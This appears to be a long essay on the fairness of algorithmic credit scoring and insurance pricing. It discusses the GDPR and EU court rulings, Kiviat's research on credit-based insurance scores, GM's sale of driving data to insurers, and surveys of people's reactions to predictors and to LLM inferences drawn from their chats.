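Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

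The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a credit bureau's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, and she had asked SCHUFA to disclose what it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court rejected the argument that bureaus only supply scores and banks make the decisions. If it had accepted that argument, borrowers might have got no explanation from either, because the bureau would claim that it had decided nothing and the lender would usually be unable to explain the score.

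The ruling depends on how the lender uses the score. If an employee really weighs it against other facts, and sometimes lends to people with poor scores, the bureau may fall outside Article 22. The bureau would still be covered if the employee simply followed the score.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims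 that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

This is more than the borrower would get from an American notice, because she learns how the lender used her data as well as which data it used. But she may not learn why the data should count, or whether the decision was right. The human review under Article 22 is more useful for challenging a mistake, since it lets her present evidence the program did not consider.

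The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using social networks as a source when they assess whether a consumer can repay. It also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when the assessment involves automated processing, so they need not prove that the decision was fully automated.

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of the data and make human oversight possible. If a decision made using such a system seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already provides this. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November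 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as credit scoring, but the GDPR applies regardless of the delay.

### Telling people before they apply

Almost all of these rights help people only after a decision, or only if they ask. Johnson, for example, had already been to the shops in question when he opened his letter.

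| Source of information | When the borrower learns | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA notice | After the refusal | The main factors the lender used |
| FCRA notice | After the refusal | Who supplied the report, and the main factors in any credit score |
| Colorado's law on denials | After the refusal | All the data the AI used |
| GDPR, general information | When the company collects her data | That it makes automated decisions, and their logic |
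| GDPR, on request | Usually after the refusal | How the company used her own data |
| Published scoring criteria | Before she applies | What counts, and how much |

In another credit card case, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, took action against CompuCredit, which lent to people with poor credit. It did so because the company had not told customers that it could cut their limits for using their cards at places such as pawnshops, bars, pool halls, massage parlours, tyre repair shops and marriage counsellors. A customer who knew the rule could have paid her marriage counsellor in cash. But she might also have put off seeing one, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would make such a rule acceptable.

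SCHUFA has tried to make its score easier to predict. It planned to introduce a redesigned score in March 2026, with twelve published criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points. The criteria include missed payments, recent applications for credit, the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long she has lived at her current address. Each is worth a set number of points, so people can work out their own score and see what lowers it.

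Few people would guess that moving house affects their credit, but anyone who reads the list can find out before signing a lease. A borrower may still have to move for work, and the list includes no reason for counting a recent move against her. Someone new to Germany, with no old bank account or credit card there, is likely to score poorly on several criteria even if she pays reliably. A lender can also combine the score with its own data, such as a borrower's income or the device she uses, so even a borrower who knows her exact score may get an unexpected refusal.

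A short list of predictors can be nearly as accurate as a long one. The ten predictors in the furniture study did as well as a bureau score that drew on bank records, personal details, and payments to shops, phone companies and utilities. Measuring how SCHUFA's simplification affected accuracy would require comparing how well the old and new scores rank the same borrowers.

The furniture study gives one estimate of what a lender loses by ignoring predictors that customers cannot foresee. If the shop relied on the bureau score alone, it would lose about five correct rankings in every hundred. Honest customers would bear some of that loss through higher prices or more refusals. Publishing the footprint rules instead of dropping them would preserve some of the benefit, though customers could easily game the ones that take little effort to meet, for example by fixing their typing.

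The balance is different for customers with no credit history, who may get no credit at all unless the lender uses the footprint. Some of them would probably accept being judged by their phone and email address if that gave them a chance of a loan. A lender could let them choose by listing the footprint data before they apply and using it only if they agree. If the lender still refused them, it would owe them the actual reason and a review by someone able to consider other evidence, such as rent paid on time.

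## May an insurer charge more for a trait with no evident link to risk?

When American Express cut Kevin Johnson's credit limit, his car insurance could have become more expensive. Most American car insurers set premiums partly by a credit-based insurance score, which uses a person's borrowing record to estimate how much they will cost in claims. A lower credit limit can reduce this score and so raise the premium of someone whose driving and debts haven't changed. Many lenders cut limits during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and policymakers objected to the effect on insurance. Fair Isaac, a company that produces the scores, replied that cardholders could still control how much they owed. Kiviat recounts the exchange in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a study of the long American dispute over these scores.

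Insurers defend the scores on the grounds of actuarial fairness, the principle that each customer's price should reflect the claims the insurer expects from them. On this view, the reason one customer costs more than another is irrelevant. In the early twentieth century, most American states adopted laws against "unfair discrimination" in car and home insurance, meaning price differences that do not reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. According to Kiviat, these laws grew out of the industry's efforts to stop insurers from ruinously undercutting each other. Regulators later came to see the rule as a matter of fairness to customers.

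Actuarial fairness does not determine which premium a person should pay, because their expected claims depend on which facts the insurer considers. The man at 83A has one expected cost as a Dutch car owner, another as a man of his age, and another as someone with a letter in his address. Each can be a correct average. Using more predictors usually brings the estimate closer to what each customer will cost. But an insurer that could foresee every claim would charge each customer for their own losses, so its policies would not protect anyone against loss.

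### When careful customers leave

Insurers also argue that ignoring a predictor can make insurance collapse through what economists call adverse selection. If everyone pays the same price, people who know they are low-risk drop out, and the price rises for those who stay.

Suppose that car insurance is voluntary and 300 drivers fall into three equal groups, with expected yearly claims of $200, $400 and $900 per driver. People dislike risk, so each driver will pay up to 50% more than their expected claims, or $300, $600 and $1,350. The insurer cannot tell the groups apart and charges everyone the average cost. These figures are invented and leave out the insurer's expenses.

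| Groups still insured | Break-even price | Group that then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| $200, $400 and $900 | $500 | $200 |
| $400 and $900 | $650 | $400 |
| $900 | $900 | None |

Two hundred drivers go uninsured, although all were willing to pay more than their own claims would cost. If the insurer could identify the groups and charge each group the expected cost of its claims, all 300 drivers would buy insurance.

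This argument is weaker for a predictor that customers cannot anticipate. The drivers in the example leave because they know they are safe. The neighbour at number 83 doesn't know that his plain house number marks him as cheaper to insure, so he has no reason to leave an insurer that ignores it. An odd predictor may sometimes stand in for something customers do know, such as how much they drive, and ignoring it could still cause some to leave. But on the whole, adverse selection better justifies asking life insurance applicants about an illness they know they have than using facts whose significance they don't know.

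Competition gives insurers a different reason to use such predictors. A rival that noticed the letter could offer the neighbour a lower price, leaving the first insurer with the more expensive customers. Once one company uses a predictor that works, others have to follow or lose money. A ban that covered every insurer would remove this pressure. Where car insurance is compulsory, drivers also cannot respond to a higher price by going without it.

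Washington State briefly banned credit-based pricing in June 2021, and *Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on home insurance. Owners with low credit scores paid about $175 a year less, and those with high scores paid about $100 more. The ban removed about 70% of the price gap between them, and the gap returned quickly when the ban ended. The researchers found no effect on how much cover people bought or whether they fell behind on their mortgages.

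The market did not unravel, but it had little opportunity to. A court overturned the ban in October 2021, and a second attempt failed in August 2022. All the owners in the study had mortgages, and lenders usually require borrowers to insure their homes. The result is still relevant to compulsory car insurance, where a ban would probably shift costs between customers without causing many of them to leave the market. It is much less relevant to life insurance, which people can choose not to buy.

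### Insurance as sharing

A rival view holds that insurance exists to share risk. People lucky enough to avoid misfortune help pay for those who are not, so it is not a problem that some customers pay for others. Kiviat describes this as the older idea. In the United States, mutual aid societies and fraternal organisations practised it until commercial insurers, which priced by risk, worked to discredit them in the early twentieth century.

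Charging every driver the same price also has drawbacks. Careful drivers can reasonably object to paying for reckless ones, and reckless drivers have less reason to slow down. Poor careful drivers can also end up subsidising rich careless ones.

Most insurance systems therefore combine the two ideas. As early as the 1880s, some American states stopped life insurers from charging Black customers more than white ones, although Black Americans died younger on average. Lawmakers could do this without disputing the statistics. Whenever the law bans a predictor, customers share the part of the risk that it would have predicted. For an odd predictor, the question is then whether all customers should share that part or only the people with the trait should bear it.

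### What credit scores predict

Fair Isaac introduced its credit-based insurance scores in 1993, and by 2005 insurers used them widely. Regulators were sceptical at first. In 1995 a lawyer at the Texas office that represents insurance customers wrote that he knew of no convincing study linking credit history to losses. Within a few years, statistical studies and visits between regulators and the companies persuaded most regulators that the scores predicted claims.

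Credit scores have a large effect on insurance prices, at least for homes. Blonz and colleagues found that in 2024, homeowners in the bottom fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the top fifth, or about 24% more, after allowing for differences in cover, location and the risk of disasters such as hurricanes and wildfires. Over the ten years of data, having a credit score in the bottom fifth rather than the top fifth raised premiums about as much as owning a home in the most disaster-prone fifth rather than the safest fifth.

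These scores predict claims, and not every accident leads to a claim. A driver with savings, for example, may pay to fix a dented door himself, without telling the insurer, so that his premium does not rise. At a congressional hearing in 2010, Representative Al Green asked industry witnesses several times whether a credit score could predict that someone would have a car accident. After some evasion, a witness said they had seen no study showing that it could.

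Blonz and colleagues separate what an insurer expects to pay into three parts, here slightly simplified:

expected claims = chance of damage × cost of the damage × chance that the customer files a claim

Suppose two homeowners each have a 10% chance a year of suffering $3,000 of damage. One has savings and would claim only half the time, so her expected claims are $150 a year. The other cannot pay for repairs and would always claim, so his expected claims are $300. He looks after his house just as well as she does, but under actuarial fairness he would pay twice as much because he is more likely to use the insurance he bought.

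Owners with low credit scores pay more for insurance per dollar of predicted disaster damage, which suggests that insurers expect them to claim more often for the same loss. Blonz and colleagues considered whether the gap arises because people with poor credit neglect their homes, but it was still there among new houses, which need less maintenance. They also considered legal disputes, but the gap was no larger in states where insurers spend more on them. This evidence is indirect because the data did not include individual claims.

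Car insurance may work differently, because a person whose car is hit has a reason to claim, whatever the driver at fault can afford. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study found that insurers paid out more for drivers with low scores, both for harm to others and for damage to the drivers' own cars. A reluctance to file claims would not easily explain the higher payouts for harm to others, though a driver with money can sometimes settle privately. Careless driving and a shortage of savings may both contribute to the correlation, and the score does not distinguish between them.

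### Unlucky or careless?

Kiviat wanted to know why the scores were so controversial in an industry whose principle seemed to justify them. She read more than 6,600 pages of documents and listened to 28 hours of recordings from hearings and meetings dating back to the early 1990s. The dispute had produced five congressional hearings and at least 17 full state investigations. She found that legislators and regulators accepted the statistics but wanted to know why the scores worked. An Allstate lawyer told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the scores' predictive power and not on any explanation for it.

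Insurers nevertheless suggested that irresponsible people both neglect their debts and drive carelessly. An executive told a hearing in Michigan that people who fail to repay debts are probably the same people who run red lights. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, instead thought that people on low incomes file claims because they choose policies with lower deductibles and cannot afford to absorb even a small loss. Many lawmakers disliked charging people more for being poor, though they were fairly comfortable with charging them more for being irresponsible.

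They also asked how people came to have low scores. Someone may miss payments because he doesn't care about his debts, or because he has lost his job or become seriously ill. The scoring program treats these people the same if their records are similar. A model law, which 29 states adopted at least in part, requires insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit suffered because of events such as illness, divorce, identity theft, a death in the family or military service overseas. Kiviat calls this "de-commensuration", which means separating people who were grouped by a single number.

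Some of the predictors in the scores seemed perverse. Borrowers whose lenders had left their balance blank were more likely to make an insurance claim. Georgia's insurance commissioner asked how a debt of unknown size could count against anyone. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents, who paid cash for everything, would pay more for insurance because they had never borrowed. Applying to several mortgage lenders to find the best rate could also lower a person's score, so many states required insurers to count applications made close together as one.

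Kiviat concludes that a prediction will cause the least controversy if people find the explanation for it morally acceptable and if it groups customers in a way that matches common ideas of good and bad behaviour. Her theory is about what people accept, and she does not claim that they are right. In a later survey, she found that ordinary Americans also draw strong moral distinctions between kinds of data, even when told that the data predict claims.

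The lawmakers argued that unlucky people did not deserve high premiums, but they rarely questioned whether lucky people deserved low ones. Total claims stay the same, so exempting one group means reducing another group's discount. Before Oregon voted in 2006 on banning insurers' use of credit scores, polls suggested the ban would pass. Insurers then spent $5 million on a campaign arguing that people with good credit should not subsidise those with bad credit, and public opinion turned against the ban. Few states have banned the practice outright.

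### Is a causal story worth having?

Michael Miller, an actuary who defended the scores at a Florida hearing in 2009, argued that every predictor would fail a causal test. A past accident does not cause the next one, he said, yet nobody objects to insurers counting it. He was right about strict causation, since a past accident is a sign of something else, perhaps a driver's habits or the roads he uses. If insurers had to prove exactly what that was, they could use almost no predictors.

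Kiviat found that most lawmakers were asking for something looser, an account that made the link seem logical or plausible. That test is too easy to pass. One could explain the house-number letter by supposing that addresses with letters are often flats in divided houses, whose residents park on crowded streets where other drivers scrape their cars. This sounds reasonable but may be false. The story about irresponsible borrowers also sounded reasonable, and it flattered everyone with good credit. A regulator who approves predictors because they sound right will tend to approve those that fit existing prejudices.

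Knowing the real cause still helps an insurer judge when a correlation will stop working. Washington's insurance commissioner justified the 2021 ban by arguing that the pandemic, and the law that let people postpone mortgage payments, had made credit records unreliable. That argument makes sense only if one has some idea of what the records normally reveal. The cause also determines whether a higher premium can make anyone safer. If drivers with low scores are careless, charging them more might lead some to drive less, but if they claim more because they have no savings, a higher premium leaves them with even less money for repairs.

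A sound rule would therefore require insurers to provide evidence that distinguishes between rival explanations. They could use their claims files to check whether drivers with low scores have more serious crashes or mainly make more small claims, and whether the difference disappears among people with similar savings. An insurer could still reach the wrong conclusion, but others could examine its evidence as well as its explanation. Small companies would find this hardest because they have fewer claims to analyse, so regulators might do better to commission the work for the whole industry.

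Even a true explanation of why a trait predicts risk does not settle whether the price is fair. The Dutch life insurer that charged more in poor postcodes could easily have explained its prices, because most people understand why poorer people tend to die younger. The objection to its prices is that they make the poor pay more, which a better explanation would not change.

### The car that reported on its driver

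In the General Motors case, the link between driving behavior and risk was obvious, but drivers did not know that anyone was using it. From 2016 to 2024, GM enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver, a program that recorded how they drove. According to *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Nguyen, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, GM presented the program as a way to become a safer driver and promised not to share the data with insurers without permission. GM then sold the data to brokers, which supplied it to insurers.

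Kenn Dahl, a 65-year-old who leased a Chevrolet near Seattle and had never been responsible for an accident, saw his premium rise by 21% in 2022. Other insurers also quoted him high prices, and an agent told him that a report from the data broker LexisNexis was one reason. Dahl requested the report, as credit reporting law entitled him to do. According to Hill's *Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies*, the 258-page report listed 640 trips that he or his wife had made over six months, with every instance of speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration. Eight insurers had asked LexisNexis about him in the previous month.

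Temeika Clay's premium rose by 80% after GM shared records of 603 driving events, according to Volvoikar (2026). This is a single case, and American car insurance was becoming more expensive for most people in those years, so the data may explain only part of the increase. Some drivers with gentle records probably paid less than they otherwise would have. Nebraska's attorney general alleges in a court filing that insurers could look up driving scores for more than sixteen million drivers, and that they used the scores to raise premiums and to cancel or refuse cover (Nebraska Attorney General). The states that settled with GM in October 2026 say it sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

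Drivers had little chance of finding out. Most joined at a dealership while buying a car. Dealers' staff allegedly received bonuses for enrolling customers, and GM ranked dealerships by how many they signed up, according to *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026). The states also alleged that GM told more than 370,000 customers that it was not monitoring them when it was. It later removed them from the program without telling them, but the data it had already sold stayed with the brokers and insurers. GM reportedly made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to LexisNexis and another broker, Verisk, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). If that covers the 10.3 million drivers in the states' count, GM made about $2 per driver.

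### Relevant and still unforeseen

Hard braking meets both of Kiviat's conditions. People easily see why it might predict a crash, and they tend to think dangerous drivers should pay more. She notes that regulators had barely questioned insurers' use of such data, although a few worried about penalising people who drive late because they work night shifts. GM's own list of bad signs included late-night driving, along with sharp turns, speeds over 80 miles an hour and passengers not wearing seatbelts.

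The drivers could not foresee who would see the record or how it would be used. Contextual integrity is easier to apply to this flow than to the inference about Jenny's pregnancy, because this flow had a sender, a recipient and a stated rule. Drivers gave GM the data to get feedback on their driving, on the promise that insurers would not receive it without permission. GM broke that promise. One could accept that insurers may price by braking and still condemn how these insurers got the data.

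Secrecy also wasted much of the safety benefit of monitoring. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that insurance based on monitored behaviour can help prevent accidents, because a driver who knows that hard braking costs money can keep more distance from the car in front. Dahl could not respond to a price he didn't know he was paying. He also could not explain the record. On one June morning, his car braked hard twice in a 7.33-mile drive, and the entry didn't show whether he had been following too closely or had braked to avoid a child.

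The FTC accused GM of misleading drivers about its Smart Driver program and collecting and selling their data without proper consent. It said in January 2025 that GM had recorded some drivers' locations every three seconds, and that some customers did not know they had joined the program. GM agreed to a settlement, which the commission made final in January 2026. The order bars GM for five years from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies such as LexisNexis. For 20 years, GM must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing such data, with exceptions for emergencies. It must also let drivers obtain and delete their data, turn off precise location tracking where the car allows it, and opt out of most other collection (FTC).

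Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, had asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. The insurers' association argued that the ban would hurt customers, reduce competition in insurance based on driving data, and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that GM's customers could still send their data directly to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. After five years, GM may share the data again if drivers expressly agree. The order therefore governs how insurers get driving data and leaves them free to charge more for hard braking.

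On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia and to obtain express consent in future (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*). A GM spokesperson said the settlement reinforced steps the company had already taken on privacy. A similar lawsuit by Texas continues.

Consent is a better remedy here than for most unanticipated inferences, because GM can tell drivers in one sentence that insurers will see how hard they brake and may charge them more. But refusing may become expensive. Suppose that everyone must be insured, and that the insurer in the invented example offers to monitor drivers and charge each group its own expected claims. The $200 group accepts, so the break-even price for everyone else rises from $500 to $650. The $400 group can now save $250 by accepting, and once it does, only the $900 group is left. A careful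 driver who refuses because she dislikes being tracked then pays $900, the same price as the riskiest group.

### What the rules require in 2026

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, is the most specific American law on unexpected predictors in insurance. It covers "external consumer data", meaning information that insurers use to supplement traditional factors, such as credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, education and occupation. Insurers may not use this data, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, religion, disability or several other protected traits. The law treats a predictor as unfair if it correlates with a protected trait and disproportionately harms people with that trait, by more than its relationship to insurance losses justifies.

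A first regulation, in force since November 2023, requires life insurers to manage this risk by keeping an inventory of the external data and models they use, making senior managers responsible for them, and having a procedure for giving customers enough information to act on an adverse decision. Colorado extended these duties to private car insurers and health insurers from October 2025. Regulators also published a draft rule in 2023 that would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and test for unequal results. Such testing would add to the inventory requirement, because an insurer can document a model thoroughly without discovering whom it harms.

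Credit scores are an obvious candidate for such testing. The FTC's 2007 study found that more than a quarter of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of credit-based insurance scores, and only 3% were in the highest tenth. Insurers could reply that the scores predict claims within each racial group. That reply carries some weight under Colorado's law, because the test includes how closely the harm matches real losses. Charging more for a letter in a house number would be lawful under this test if it affected all protected groups equally, even if nobody could explain the letter's link to risk.

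The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by late 2025 about half of US states had issued it in some form. It creates no new prohibitions but reminds insurers that existing law applies to decisions made with AI, so these must not be inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory. It also calls for insurers to have a written program for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from other companies, and to tell customers when they use AI. The rule against arbitrary decisions might not cover a predictor with no evident link to risk, because a regulator who believes in actuarial fairness could accept a reliable correlation as reason enough to use it.

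The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Before using such a system, an insurer must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to credit scoring systems. The planned delay to December 2027 also covers these rules. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list, so the delay doesn't affect the man at 83A. The rules would cover the life insurer that priced by postcode only if its software counted as AI, and a simple table of postcodes probably wouldn't.

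None of these rules requires an insurer to show a customer why a predictor is related to risk. California comes closer for car insurance by limiting insurers to approved factors. The most important must be a driver's safety record, yearly mileage and years of experience, and any others must have a substantial relationship to losses. GM sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians, but the California Attorney General found that their premiums had not risen, probably because insurers there may not use driving data to set rates. Californians can learn which factors count before they buy a car or a policy, but careful drivers cannot earn a discount by letting an insurer monitor their braking.

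## Which inferences do people find acceptable?

Kiviat studied the legislators who argued over insurers' use of credit scores, and she also asked ordinary Americans which predictors they thought were fair. The polling firm YouGov put her questions to 1,095 adults in February 2019, and she weighted their answers to match the US population.

Each respondent read about two companies. A car insurer planned to predict who would file a claim, and a lender planned to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both would charge risky customers more or turn them away. Kiviat told respondents that, according to each company's statistical analysis, every type of information on its list helped to predict the outcome. In effect, she offered them American Express's "purely math" defence and asked whether it was enough. They rated 16 types of information for each company, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).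 These are some of the average ratings from Kiviat's survey:

| Information | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Paying rent on time | Not asked | 3.97 |
| Credit score or report | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Hard braking and sharp turns | 3.20 | Not asked |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
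| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Respondents considered using browsing history or grocery purchases about as unfair as using race. They also judged the same information differently depending on who used it. Three-quarters thought it fair for an insurer to consider speeding tickets, but only a third thought so for a lender. 68% thought it fair for a lender to consider credit records, compared with 36% for an insurer.

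An average near the middle can hide strong disagreement. Twenty percent of respondents thought it very fair for an insurer to track how people drive, and 19% thought it very unfair. Respondents were also evenly split on whether a lender may consider how often someone has moved house.

### The reasons people gave

Kiviat asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. Those who called a predictor fair usually said it was related to the outcome. A few accepted the statistics as enough, but most gave their own explanation of the connection. Some reasoned that a person who pays the television bill on time will probably pay a loan on time too. Others treated the information as a sign of character, assuming, for example, that people who are responsible with credit are also responsible drivers. Kiviat points out that explanations based on character apply more widely, because they can connect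 parts of life that have little in common.

Respondents who called a predictor unfair sometimes said it was irrelevant, but more often they objected that it lumped together people who differ morally. One wrote of night driving: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." This objection helps explain why half of respondents accepted an insurer's use of data on hard braking, but only about 30% accepted its use of data on when or where people drive. GM's Smart Driver program recorded both kinds of data.

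Some respondents complained that a group average might be wrong about them personally. One had moved often when young but had never failed to repay a loan. Kiviat argues that people object to grouping when the group includes people who they think deserve different treatment. They readily accept the use of accident history, though this also means judging drivers by what happened to others with similar records.

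Kiviat did not tell respondents how the companies would obtain the information or which customers would pay more. She also chose two predictions that most people already regard as legitimate for a company to make. She therefore thinks her results may overstate how comfortable Americans are with companies' use of their data.

### The Dutch survey

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues put short examples of insurance pricing to 999 adults from a Dutch online panel. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each practice was fair, that it let the customer influence the premium, and that it was logical. The averages for some of the examples were:

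| Premium depends on | Fair | Customer can influence it | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, recorded by a tracker | 3.30 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| Age | 2.76 | 2.35 | 2.98 |
| Daily steps (life insurance) | 2.07 | 2.81 | 2.06 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Letter in the house number | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| Odd or even house number | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.37 |

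Only the tracker and the price of the car scored above 3, the neutral point, for fairness. Respondents often gave higher fairness scores to factors they thought customers could influence more, but the step counter was an exception. They thought customers had more influence over their steps than over their age, yet considered pricing by steps less fair than pricing by age. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that some people may have sore legs or no time to walk, or may prefer exercise that a step counter misses.

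Fairness ratings followed logic ratings more closely. Apart from three examples about poverty and migration, the survey covered eleven predictors, and their order is the same for logic as for fairness, except that the top two swap places. The researchers report that perceived logic accounts for 84% of the variation in fairness ratings, and perceived influence for 54%. However, these percentages appear to come from comparing respondents' overall averages, not the practices. Someone who distrusts insurers may rate everything low, which would make the ratings look more closely connected than they are.

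Some answers suggest that respondents were expressing general approval or disapproval instead of answering the exact question. They said customers had slightly more influence over a premium based on age than over one based on car colour, although people can choose the colour of their next car but not their age. They also found it illogical (2.01) to charge more for burglary insurance where there are more burglaries. The connection is clear, but the question added that poorer people would pay more on average. Some respondents may have called the practice illogical because they disliked that effect.

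Kiviat left that effect out of her scenarios, and it seems to matter. In another example, based on the Dutch life insurer that charged more in poor postcodes, respondents rated the practice 2.19 for fairness. The rating fell to 1.99 when the researchers added that people with a migration background would therefore pay more on average.

The panel was reasonably but not fully representative of Dutch adults, and half of respondents finished within about eight minutes. Kiviat told respondents that each predictor worked, but these researchers did not, so a low rating for the letter in a house number may partly reflect doubt that it predicts anything.

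### Seeing one's own inferences

Both surveys asked about imaginary customers. Monteiro and colleagues instead showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chats. Participants uploaded their chat histories to the researchers' program, the Reflective Layer, which took up to 100 recent conversations and up to four messages from each. One model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew inferences from those facts. For example, it might infer that a software engineer at Google earns $180,000 to $250,000.

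The program produced an average of 411 inferences per person from 208 messages. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it. After exploring the results, they rated about twelve inferences each, 215 in total. Participants chose half of these, and the program selected the other half for being especially sensitive.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the 18 participants gave an average rating of 4.33 for how interested they felt and 1.67 for how upset they felt. Their average comfort with the inferences was 3.97, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one.

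Participants' comfort averaged 4.82 for the 82 inferences they found least intrusive and least surprising, 3.17 for the 12 they found intrusive but had expected, and 1.74 for the 23 they found both intrusive and surprising. Surprise seems to make people considerably less comfortable with an intrusive inference, although 12 ratings is a small group for comparison. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she had not expected the system to reach it from her earlier conversations.

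### Wrong about the person, or right about too much

Some inferences made participants uncomfortable by misrepresenting them. Participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences low on both accuracy and comfort. In one case, the program took a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request.

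Mistakes are common when models infer traits from chats. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), outside annotators checked traits that a model had extracted from real and artificial chats. Another model then sorted the cases the annotators were unsure about. About 54% of these cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, the first model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as inferring five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

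Monteiro and colleagues call an inference an overstep if the user considers it accurate but sees little value in the system knowing it. This applied to 23 of the 166 inferences that participants rated accurate. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another agreed with an inference about her planning habits but saw no reason for the system to know it. Some accurate inferences also exposed things that participants wanted to keep hidden. One person felt that a correct inference about legal records and gender identity was a violation, especially in the current political climate.

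Misrepresentations and oversteps need different remedies. Users can correct a false inference, but when an inference was accurate, participants wanted to limit who could use it. Better models should misrepresent people less often, but they may overstep more often because they can infer more from the same messages.

### Who may use the inference

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the assistant's provider would use the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 when third-party tools would use it to act for the user. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the provider. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something useful in return, but had no such arrangement with advertisers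 or third-party tools.

After the researchers controlled for participants' other ratings, surprising inferences made participants less comfortable with advertisers and third-party tools, but had no clear effect on their comfort with the provider. Comfort with the provider depended most on whether participants thought it would be valuable for the system to know the fact. They may have overestimated that value. When Zhang and colleagues had people compare personalised answers with generic ones, the personalised answers were no better in 54.6% of cases.

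Each of these questions combined a recipient with a purpose, so Monteiro and colleagues cannot tell which mattered. Some participants did not know what an action-taking third party was. The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and people who would hate to have a program analyse their chats were unlikely to volunteer. The Reflective Layer shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers or stores.

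A larger study seems to contradict the finding about recipients. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 short scenarios each, in which their conversations were shared. Neither the recipient (for example, a hospital, an insurer or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference to their judgments. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details did.

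The two results may be compatible. All of Tran and colleagues' scenarios involved passing conversations on to someone. Monteiro and colleagues found that ratings differed greatly between the provider and outsiders, but little between the two kinds of outsider, which received identical ratings for 137 of the 215 inferences. People may care mainly about whether the information leaves the service they chose, and much less about where it goes next. But Tran and colleagues asked about whole conversations, and people might distinguish more between recipients if they saw a specific conclusion about their health.

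### Is it enough to warn people?

In the two insurance surveys, the researchers named each predictor before asking about it, so respondents were not caught by surprise. Most still objected to the odd predictors. These results suggest that telling customers about the use of the letter in their house number would let them anticipate it but would not make them think the surcharge was fair. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were also only lukewarm about inferences that were intrusive but expected.

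Being able to change the predictor isn't enough to make an inference acceptable either. People choose which groceries they buy and which websites they visit, yet Kiviat's respondents ranked both near the bottom for fairness, alongside race. A car insurer that announced it used grocery purchases to set prices would meet Jorgensen's control and transparency conditions, but about three-quarters of Kiviat's respondents would still think the practice unfair, in line with Underwood's objection to using private behaviour. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted a different kind of control, over what happens to an inference after the system has made it.

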